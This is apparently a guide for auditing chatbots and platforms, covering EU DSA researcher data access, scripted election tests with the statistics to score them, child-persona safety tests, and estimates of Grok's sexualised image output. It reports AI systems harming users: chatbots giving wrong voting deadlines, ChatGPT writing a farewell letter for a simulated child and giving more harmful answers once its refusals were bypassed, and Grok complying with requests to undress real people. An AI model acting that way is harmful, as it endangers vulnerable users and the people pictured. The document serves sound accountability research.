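The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as very large because they reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. There are 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Article 40 requires their providers to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental well-being.

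Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. The researcher applies directly to the company, which must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers qualify only if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and take only what they need for research on systemic risks.

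A campaign group or a non-profit newsroom can meet these conditions, because paragraph 12 expressly includes researchers at non-profit bodies and does not require a link to a university. If the company refuses, the researcher can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission. The Commission does not rule on individual cases, but it can act if the complaints suggest a pattern.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, such as internal counts of reported content or the results of a platform's own experiments. Only vetted researchers can obtain these data, and a regulator decides who qualifies:

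1. The researchers apply through an EU-wide portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base.
2. If they apply at home, that regulator adds an initial assessment and passes the application on. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator either sends the company a formal request for the data or tells the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
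4. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request because it does not have the data, or because release would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal, but they can lead to tighter conditions of access. The company can also propose mediation, which does not bind the regulator.
5. The researchers receive the data, or analyse them inside a secure environment from which they cannot take them away.

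Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven criteria, and an application must meet all of them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, have adequate data protection, show that they need the data and the period requested, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

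The first criterion excludes many civil-society auditors. EU law defines a research organisation as a university, an institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The organisation must also work on a not-for-profit basis, put all its profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. The preamble to the Digital Services Act allows this definition to include civil-society organisations that conduct scientific research in support of their public-interest mission. A non-profit with its own research department can therefore argue that it qualifies, but a union or a newsroom will usually need a university partner.

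Even a university post does not guarantee approval. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data, some of it non-public, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of the seven criteria. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It also wanted more information on their commercial independence, data security, choice of data and time frames, and plans for publication.

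They advise treating an application as a legal procedure rather than a grant proposal, and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible, but it adds to the cost, and few campaign groups have such staff.

Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. According to the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report*, participants suggested making a broad first request and using the results to narrow later ones. The Irish refusal shows that this is risky, because an exploratory request makes it harder to prove that each item is necessary. The data catalogues that the Act expects companies to publish should help, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described them as underdeveloped and superficial in a September 2026 keynote, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

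### How Article 40 has worked

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested the public-data route on several companies while building a system to detect promotion of "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly straightforward, but that Meta's official tool came with burdensome terms, some of which made it harder to report content that broke the rules.

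X rejected the June 2025 request, saying AlgorithmWatch had not shown a connection to systemic risks in the EU. That reason is hard to defend, since the Act names gender-based violence among those risks. Other researchers had received rejections with the same wording. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form in July and later emailed staff, but received no answer.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It attributed €40 million to the failures on researcher access, and the rest to X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. Its detailed reasons became public in January 2026, when a US House committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026) discuss the findings on access in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for organisations that want wider access, but the figures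 they cite come from the Commission's decision. For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees assessing requests, all part-time.

The decision also settles several points in researchers' favour, at least for now. Companies cannot reject applicants merely because they lack an institution or live outside the EU. Charging for access, particularly without a free alternative, unlawfully restricts research. The access X had offered matched a commercial package that costs at least $5,000 a month. A company's terms cannot forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. Those researchers do not have to ask permission first, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

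These gains may not last. X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. One of xAI's eight grounds is that the Commission read paragraph 12 too broadly, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). If the court agrees, researchers could lose the protection for scraping that depends on that reading. Auditors who rely on this protection should have another source of data ready.

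Approval rates vary widely between companies. In the March 2026 talk that Bruns reports, Seiling and Graf said that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. It is unclear whether these figures come from the platforms' own reports or from researchers who volunteered their results. Researchers whose applications are approved can still get poor data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok, like Meta, was failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

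The route to non-public data had produced almost nothing by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. The Commission described them as under assessment and gave no number of refusals, although the Irish regulator had turned down Goanta and Iamnitchi three months earlier. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained data. On 16 September, when the portal had been open for almost eleven months, Weller told the conference that regulators had still approved no applications. Someone planning an audit around an election or a court date cannot rely on getting data this way.

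### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). It was harder to decide whether a service that composes answers rather than listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that it should count as one. Weller called the label odd but noted that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the Act has no separate category for AI services.

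OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply. After that, vetted researchers should be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT. For example, they could ask for the counts behind OpenAI's estimate of mania and psychosis among its users, since serious harm to mental well-being is one of the listed risks. They would have to convince the Irish regulator or its counterpart that they need the data and can protect it.

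It is less clear whether paragraph 12 protects audits of ChatGPT. The X decision concerned posts already on a public page, whereas ChatGPT writes each answer on request, and most conversations are private. A researcher could argue that answers available to any visitor are publicly accessible data, so OpenAI cannot forbid eligible researchers to collect them automatically. OpenAI could reply that the paragraph covers only existing material. Until a regulator or court decides, an auditor who runs thousands of automated questions through the chat window cannot assume that Article 40 protects the test.

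The designation also doesn't help the tenant who got a wrong answer about benefits from the council's chatbot. Even if the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, it is a separate service with far fewer than 45 million users.

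## Testing a system with scripted questions and invented users

An auditor can put a fixed list of questions to the council's chatbot and score the answers without any special access. This scripted test can show how often the chatbot fails on those questions, provided the auditor settles the design before looking at any results.

The American non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to run a large scripted test for the 2026 midterm elections. The firm tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (IFPG and Gardner, 2026) reports that the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and state governor by late October.

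In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the other four would have averaged about 7%. The 13.9% therefore depends heavily on which products the testers chose. Three of the seven are Google's, and a simple average gives Claude as much weight as ChatGPT, regardless of how many voters use each.

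### Where the questions come from

Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete, the suggestions that appear as someone types a search. This is a good defence against the charge that the auditor wrote questions to make the chatbots fail. But people often write longer messages to a chatbot than they type into a search box, so autocomplete is a better guide to the topics voters ask about than to how they word their questions to a chatbot.

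The choice of places also affects an audit's results. For their election audit, de la Fuente and colleagues put 400 prompts to each of six models. ISD says they chose ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or might soon change. Chatbots are more likely to give outdated answers for such states, so testing there is a good way to find errors, but the results are a poor basis for estimating a national failure rate.

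The IFPG test also included hostile questions, based on the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of the chatbots' citations on these questions, while local news rose to 31%. So the slant of a question changes which sources the chatbots cite. The result can't show whether chatbots treat the two parties differently, which would require matching questions about Republicans.

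For the council's chatbot, the auditor could draw most questions from the complaints log and advice centres' records, then add a separate group about rare but serious situations, such as an appeal that is nearly out of time. Each question should carry a note of its source, because the auditor will need it to interpret the failure rate.

### Invented users

A persona is an invented user with a fixed set of traits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used one to test how OpenAI handles reports of harmful content in the EU. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the researchers opened an account as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and routed their connection through Ireland. They changed only the default setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. Another tester can rebuild the account from details like these.

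To trace a difference in a chatbot's answers to one trait of an invented user, the auditor has to change only that trait. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR, the American public broadcaster, asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as three invented New Yorkers. One was a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, another was an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and the third was a conservative in the west of the state who opposed gun regulations. Four chatbots eventually gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent. The reason may be the independent's politics, or that the cost of living doesn't point to a party as clearly as guns or abortion do. NPR could have separated these explanations by giving all three users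 the same address and main concern.

The States United Democracy Center's *Intelligence Gaps* warns that account history may also affect the answers. An auditor who wants comparable results should therefore start each run in a fresh account or with memory off. To learn how history changes the answers, the auditor can give two otherwise identical personas different account histories.

### The interface

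Anthropic disputed the IFPG result, saying that part of the test used the developer interface and that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's account of NPR's story, the testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Claude and ChatGPT were about 23 percentage points apart on voting questions, far more than the average gap that Wang and colleagues found between the two routes, although that gap varied widely from test to test. Readers can't tell much from the word "comparable" without the number of questions and both failure rates. An auditor should put the same few hundred questions through both routes on the same day and publish both sets of scores. If only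 one route had web search on, that alone could explain a wrong deadline, because a model without search relies on training data that may predate the current rules.

### How many answers, and how many repeats

Suppose the auditor scores a random sample of a chatbot's answers and 14% are wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the failure rate as a fraction and n is the number of answers.

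| Answers scored | Wrong answers | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 4.8 points | 9.2% to 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 2.2 points | 11.8% to 16.2% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, and splitting the sample among products widens the margin for each one. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner do not give the size of the October sample in their summary, but if it was 1,000 answers split equally among the seven products, each would have about 143. Claude's one in three would then have a margin of nearly 8 points and ChatGPT's one in ten a margin of about 5, so the difference between them would be clear. The 8-point difference between Claude and Copilot would have a margin of about 10.5 points, so the auditor could not say which was worse.

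The formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. If an auditor sees no failures in n independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. With no failures in 200 answers, for example, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or one user in 67.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so asking it only once can miss a fault. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs have about a 3% chance. Ten wrong answers to one question are still not ten separate faults, because the answers may not be independent. If the chatbot's search tool keeps finding last year's benefit rates, for example, all ten answers will probably be wrong for that same reason.

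Statisticians deal with this by estimating how alike the repeats are. Let r be 0 when two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 when every repeat gets the same score. Then

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × r)

If 100 questions are asked ten times each and r is 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as precise an estimate as 182 independent answers. The table shows the margin of error on a 14% failure rate for three ways of collecting 1,000 answers.

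| Design | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, asked once | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 questions, asked twice | 2.2 points | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 questions, asked ten times | 2.2 points | 5.0 points | 6.8 points |

Adding questions is nearly always a better use of effort than repeating the same ones, unless the auditor wants to know how reliably the chatbot handles one particular question. An auditor who would rather not estimate r can work out a failure rate for each question and calculate the margin of error from how much those rates vary, treating each question as a single observation.

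### Comparison groups and paired tests

To interpret a failure rate of 20% in Polish, an auditor needs to know the rate in English. The IFPG testers added Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the answers about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The gap is large, but it may not hold for other questions because only four were tested.

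Asking the same questions in both languages makes this a paired test. (Housing groups use the same idea when they send two testers to one landlord.) Suppose the auditor puts 200 questions to the council's chatbot, each once in English and once in Polish, and gets these invented results:

| | Polish answer right | Polish answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English answer right | 158 | 22 |
| English answer wrong | 2 | 18 |

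The chatbot got 20 questions wrong in English (10%) and 40 wrong in Polish (20%). The 158 questions it got right in both languages and the 18 it got wrong in both don't help show which language does worse. Of the other 24, it got 22 wrong only in Polish and 2 wrong only in English. If language made no difference, each of these 24 would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about twelve of each. Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 2 about four times in 100,000, according to the exact form of McNemar's test.

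The auditor also needs the size of the difference. With b and c as the two kinds of mismatch and n as the number of pairs,

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

which comes to 4.6 points here. The chatbot was wrong in Polish ten points more often, give or take 4.6. Had the auditor used 200 questions in English and 200 different ones in Polish, the margin would have been 6.9. Pairing helped because hard questions tended to trip the chatbot in both languages, and comparing each question with itself removes that variation.

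A single mismatched pair doesn't show that the chatbot treats the two languages differently, since it might have answered the same English question differently a minute later. Random mismatches should favor each language about equally often, so only an imbalance counts as evidence. A fluent speaker should check that each translation has the same meaning as the original, and auditors should submit the two versions in random order and close together, to avoid an update between them.

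An auditor who compares ten languages with English has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold, if the comparisons are independent. The auditor should therefore write down the main comparison before testing begins. Analysing answers that vary by user can be hard even for specialists. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu quotes researchers who thought it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyse their data rigorously.

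### Scoring rules

The same answers can produce very different failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) covered Forum AI's test of four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, the figure was 90%. Both numbers are legitimate, but the second relies much more on the scorers' judgement.

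IFPG's two figures are more useful because the 5.9% covers only errors with a practical consequence. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district later than the real ones. An auditor should still report the wider category. The AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), an earlier test of voting answers, argues that hundreds of small mistakes can add up until voters find the process overwhelming and give up.

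Several awkward cases need a written rule in advance:

- **Refusals.** Suppose a chatbot declines 32 of 100 questions and gets seven of the rest wrong. Its failure rate is 7% of all questions, 10% of those it answered, or 39% if a refusal counts as a failure.
- **The unit.** In NPR's test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. Scored on first replies, none failed. Scored on whole conversations, four did.
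- **Missing help.** An answer can be accurate and still leave out where to check it. The States United Democracy Center found that AI platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.
- **Bad sources.** On 20 October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing its survey data. Its polls had already reached AI answers about 15 races, according to Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*. A scorer who checked those answers a week earlier would probably have marked them correct.

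In the last case, the auditor can score an answer against what a careful person could have known on the day it was given, and record later corrections separately.

### Agreement between scorers

At least two people should score the same answers without seeing each other's marks or, if possible, which chatbot wrote each answer. Raw agreement flatters them when failures are rare. Suppose two scorers each mark 14% of answers wrong and agree on 90% of all answers. If they had handed out those marks at random, they would still have agreed 76% of the time, because both would have marked most answers correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

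kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.90 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.58. That is low enough to justify reviewing the disputed answers and tightening the definitions before scoring the rest.

The AI Democracy Projects counted an answer as inaccurate when a majority of its testers did, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Some answers were easy to judge, such as Llama 2's claim that Californians can vote by text message. Other verdicts were closer to matters of opinion. When Claude called the allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", the testers classed this as misleading because official reviews had upheld the result. VOA reports that 51% of answers were rated inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased, with some answers counted in more than one category. An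 auditor should publish the level of agreement for each category, since scorers who agree well on dates may hardly agree on a category as loose as "harmful".

### Date and version

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT was now drawing on voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials. IFPG's sample comes from the same month, so its figure of "one in ten" for ChatGPT may mix answers from before and after the change, and the rate on election day could have been higher or lower. An auditor who records the date and time of every answer can split the results when a company announces an update.

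Repeating the test is better still. In 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July until the November election, collecting more than 16 million answers, enough for about 110 full rounds (Fortune, 2025). A small group can't test on that scale, but it can ask fifty core questions every week and the full list only at the start and end of the test period.

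### Simulated children and ChatGPT

In November 2026 a campaign group published *Safety Not Found*, a test of OpenAI's promises about children. The promises covered alerts to parents, safeguards around self-harm and suicide, and "age-appropriate" behaviour that would reduce emotional dependence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that testers who posed as children judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, and 82% when they used simple ways round its refusals. ChatGPT also wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. When a simulated child appeared to be in crisis, it almost never alerted the parents.

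IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) describes a test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN, which used accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. CCDH was still using "Hate" in its name when the article appeared in March 2026. Newsroom America calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, but evidently means the same organisation, because it credits the group with *Fake Friend*, which CCDH published in 2025.

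The 41% figure is hard to judge because the Newsroom America story, which follows the group's own release, does not include the number of responses, the rules for calling one harmful, or a reply from OpenAI.

The 2025 test is better documented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025) used three 13-year-old personas, built around mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, each guided by a list of 20 prompts. The researchers recorded their screens during conversations of up to two hours. Education Week (2025) reports that 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) were harmful.

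The test collected 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, an average of 20 per prompt. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would be 2.8 points. If every repeat of a prompt got the same score, the test would be equivalent to only 60 responses, and the margin would be 12.6 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. The fall from 53% to 41% is evidence that ChatGPT became safer only if the group used the same prompts and scoring both times.

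The finding about failed alerts is better supported, because another organisation found the same problem. OpenAI announced a teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. ChatGPT still explicitly refused sexual roleplay after the launch, but some other protections got worse. A comparison like this works best when testers use the same prompts on both dates, and even then the results also reflect any other changes OpenAI made in between.

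An alert is also easier to score than a harmful answer, because the auditor only has to check whether it arrived. If a company promises that an alert will always arrive, a single well-documented failure disproves the promise, and the auditor needs a large sample only to estimate how often alerts fail. The same is true of a flat ban on recommending candidates, which "has to work every time", as Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR.

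### What the rate says about ordinary use

OpenAI said that NPR's voting test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during one week of September 2026.

These replies are fair when the claim is about how often the system fails. A margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions get picked, and it can't correct a list that differs from what people really ask. Suppose the council's chatbot gets 4% of routine questions wrong and 30% of questions about exceptions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 17%. If only one real question in twenty concerns an exception, the rate in ordinary use is 5.3%. Anyone who knows the real mix can reweight the results this way, so the auditor should record each question's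 type and source. The council has the real mix in its logs, so if it objects to the 17%, it can fairly be asked to publish that mix.

The companies' own figures have limits too, since Anthropic's September sample came well before the election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. NPR had asked about governor, attorney general, comptroller and the state legislature. A test that asked about judges and ballot measures would have been closer to the situations in which people rely on the chatbot's judgement, and less open to OpenAI's objection.

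A small share of conversations can also matter a great deal if the harm is serious. A child in crisis is not a typical ChatGPT user, so the average response to teenagers is a poor guide to what that child would receive. For such cases, the auditor should report a failure rate for a named situation. The number of children in that situation has to be estimated from other evidence.

A wrong answer also doesn't always mislead someone. One voter may already know the date or check it elsewhere, while another acts on the wrong date and loses the chance to vote. Scripted tests involve no real voters, so they can't distinguish these cases. To do that, researchers have to study people. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined whether people in Britain used AI for political information and how that affected what they knew.

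## Measuring what a system did to its users

An auditor needs records of what a system did to real people to find out how often it harmed them. Grok, xAI's chatbot on its social network X, posts the images people ask for as public replies, so outsiders can collect and count them. But grocery and ride-hailing apps show each user prices privately, so the auditor has to ask users for copies.

### From a sample to a total

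On 29 December 2025 X introduced a one-click feature for editing pictures with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women in ordinary photographs. The figure of about 3 million images in the OECD's incident monitor matches the estimate in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok had produced over eleven days, classified them, and scaled the results up to the full 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts:

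| | Found in the sample | Share | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images that probably show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Each estimate is a share multiplied by the total number of images, which was about 4.62 million before rounding. The usual formula gives the 65% share a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or 31,000 images. Accounting only for sampling error, the estimate for that share ranges from 2.97 to 3.03 million.

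The margin on the second share is 0.1 percentage points, which is a fifth of the estimate. The total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, so 23,338 is more precise than the data supports. For a rare category, the margin as a fraction of the estimate is roughly 2 ÷ √(cases found), or 20% with 101 cases.

An auditor can narrow the margin of error by finding more cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Its staff are more likely to sample posts that a safety model rates as risky, and they give those posts proportionally less weight in the total. They also count views rather than posts. CCDH counted images, so an image that nobody opened counted as much as one that a million people saw.

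Neither margin accounts for error in the 4.6 million total. If the real total were 5% lower, the estimate of sexualised images would fall by 150,000, about five times the sampling margin.

### When the classifier is wrong

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH used an AI tool to identify the sexualised images. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner, in *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, that the sample was "manually reviewed". It matters which images people checked, because a classifier's mistakes can change the total much more than sampling error does.

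Let r be the share of sexualised images that the classifier catches, and f the share of other images that it flags by mistake. Then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI models that grade text. The table applies the correction to CCDH's 65%, using invented error rates.

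| Sexualised images caught (r) | Other images flagged by mistake (f) | True share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 64.7% | 2.99 million |
| 98% | 15% | 60.2% | 2.78 million |
| 85% | 5% | 75.0% | 3.46 million |

In the first row the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. In the second the total drops by 220,000, seven times the sampling margin, and in the third it rises by 460,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is poor. If r is 60% and f is 40%, a one-point error in the measured share moves the corrected share by five points.

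For the images of children, false alarms matter most. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would produce about 100 flags in a sample of 20,000 that contained no such images. Dobi and colleagues find the same at Pinterest, where they tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms.

Measuring such a low error rate is hard. Even if the classifier flagged none of 1,000 images that show no children, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would account for more than half of the 0.5%. Having someone look at all 101 flagged images is much easier, but it would not settle disputes about apparent age or find the images that the classifier missed. If the classifier caught only 80% of the images that show children, 101 confirmed images would imply about 126 in the sample and 29,000 overall.

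Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, of Delft University of Technology, did this kind of check on a larger scale in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). They collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had restricted the feature, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526. The review cut the rate from 5.3% to 3.05% of the conversations analysed, a change about fifteen times as large as the margin of sampling error.

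The 3.05% is still uncertain. The model could not retrieve the pictures for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If every one of these had contained an intimate image, the rate would be 5.8%. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so the real margin of sampling error is wider than the formula gives. The researchers collected Grok's latest conversations, around twenty at a time, at random moments. This gives quiet hours as much weight as busy ones, which would bias the rate if people asked for different things at different times of day.

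### Why the Grok estimates differ

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published The New York Times's estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* on the same day CCDH published its own. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. X and xAI did not respond to their requests for comment.

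Two weeks earlier, the European non-profit AI Forensics had published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which collected 20,000 images and used Google's Gemini to classify them. People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, appeared in 53% of the images.

These estimates of 41%, 53% and 65% look as if they conflict, but they count different things:

| | Images from | Images classified | What counted | Share | Women only |
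|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | Up to about 43% |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the last column, which counts only women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, and 81% of 53% is 43%. Newswav reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women, which is at most about 43% of 4.6 million.

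The figures may agree partly by chance. CCDH counted swimwear, but also sexual poses and fluids, which can appear in images of fully dressed people. The periods also differ. Grok posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, so much of Bouchaud's period came before the surge. His images came from about 8,500 users, and several edits of the same photograph are not independent. Bouchaud checked the classifier's results by hand on only 100 images, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

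The definitions matter even more for children. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, a category that includes adults of 18 and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud looked through them by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's figure for sexualised images of children was 0.5%.

CCDH did not assess consent. According to Engadget, it did not look at what users had asked for, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with images that Grok made from text alone. If a woman asked Grok to put her own picture on a beach, that image would count too. CCDH's sample therefore can't support the title of the OECD entry, which refers to millions of "non-consensual" images.

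An auditor can better judge whether users had permission by reading their requests. In 57 of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. In the other 1,469, they referred to someone else. Most of those 1,469 users probably had no permission, but an auditor cannot prove this from the wording, and a user can falsely claim to be the person pictured. The researchers therefore give a range, from 2.94% without the 57 cases to 3.05% with them.

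### Measuring again after the restrictions

X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on about 9 January 2026 and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in a second measurement, on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%.

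AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. That is likely, but the mix of users had also changed. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. An auditor could separate the two effects by comparing verified users' images from both periods. The Delft team's later figure of about 3% does not show a further fall, because it covers only explicit requests for intimate images of real people.

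The result also applies only to Grok's replies on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X's public threads and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics does not explain in its policy brief how it chose those conversations, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for Grok's app or website. Still, an auditor who had measured only X would have missed a continuing problem.

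### Comparing shoppers' prices

The American grocery service Instacart may show two customers different prices for the same box of cereal, so sampling a public page would not reveal what each customer sees. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), produced with Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union, relied on volunteers. In five tests in September 2025, they opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. They sent in screenshots without buying anything.

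The design rules out several innocent explanations. Prices could not have changed between one shopper's visit and the next, and the tests mostly used in-store pickup so that delivery would not affect the comparison. In one test the volunteers sat together in a conference room, so their locations did not differ.

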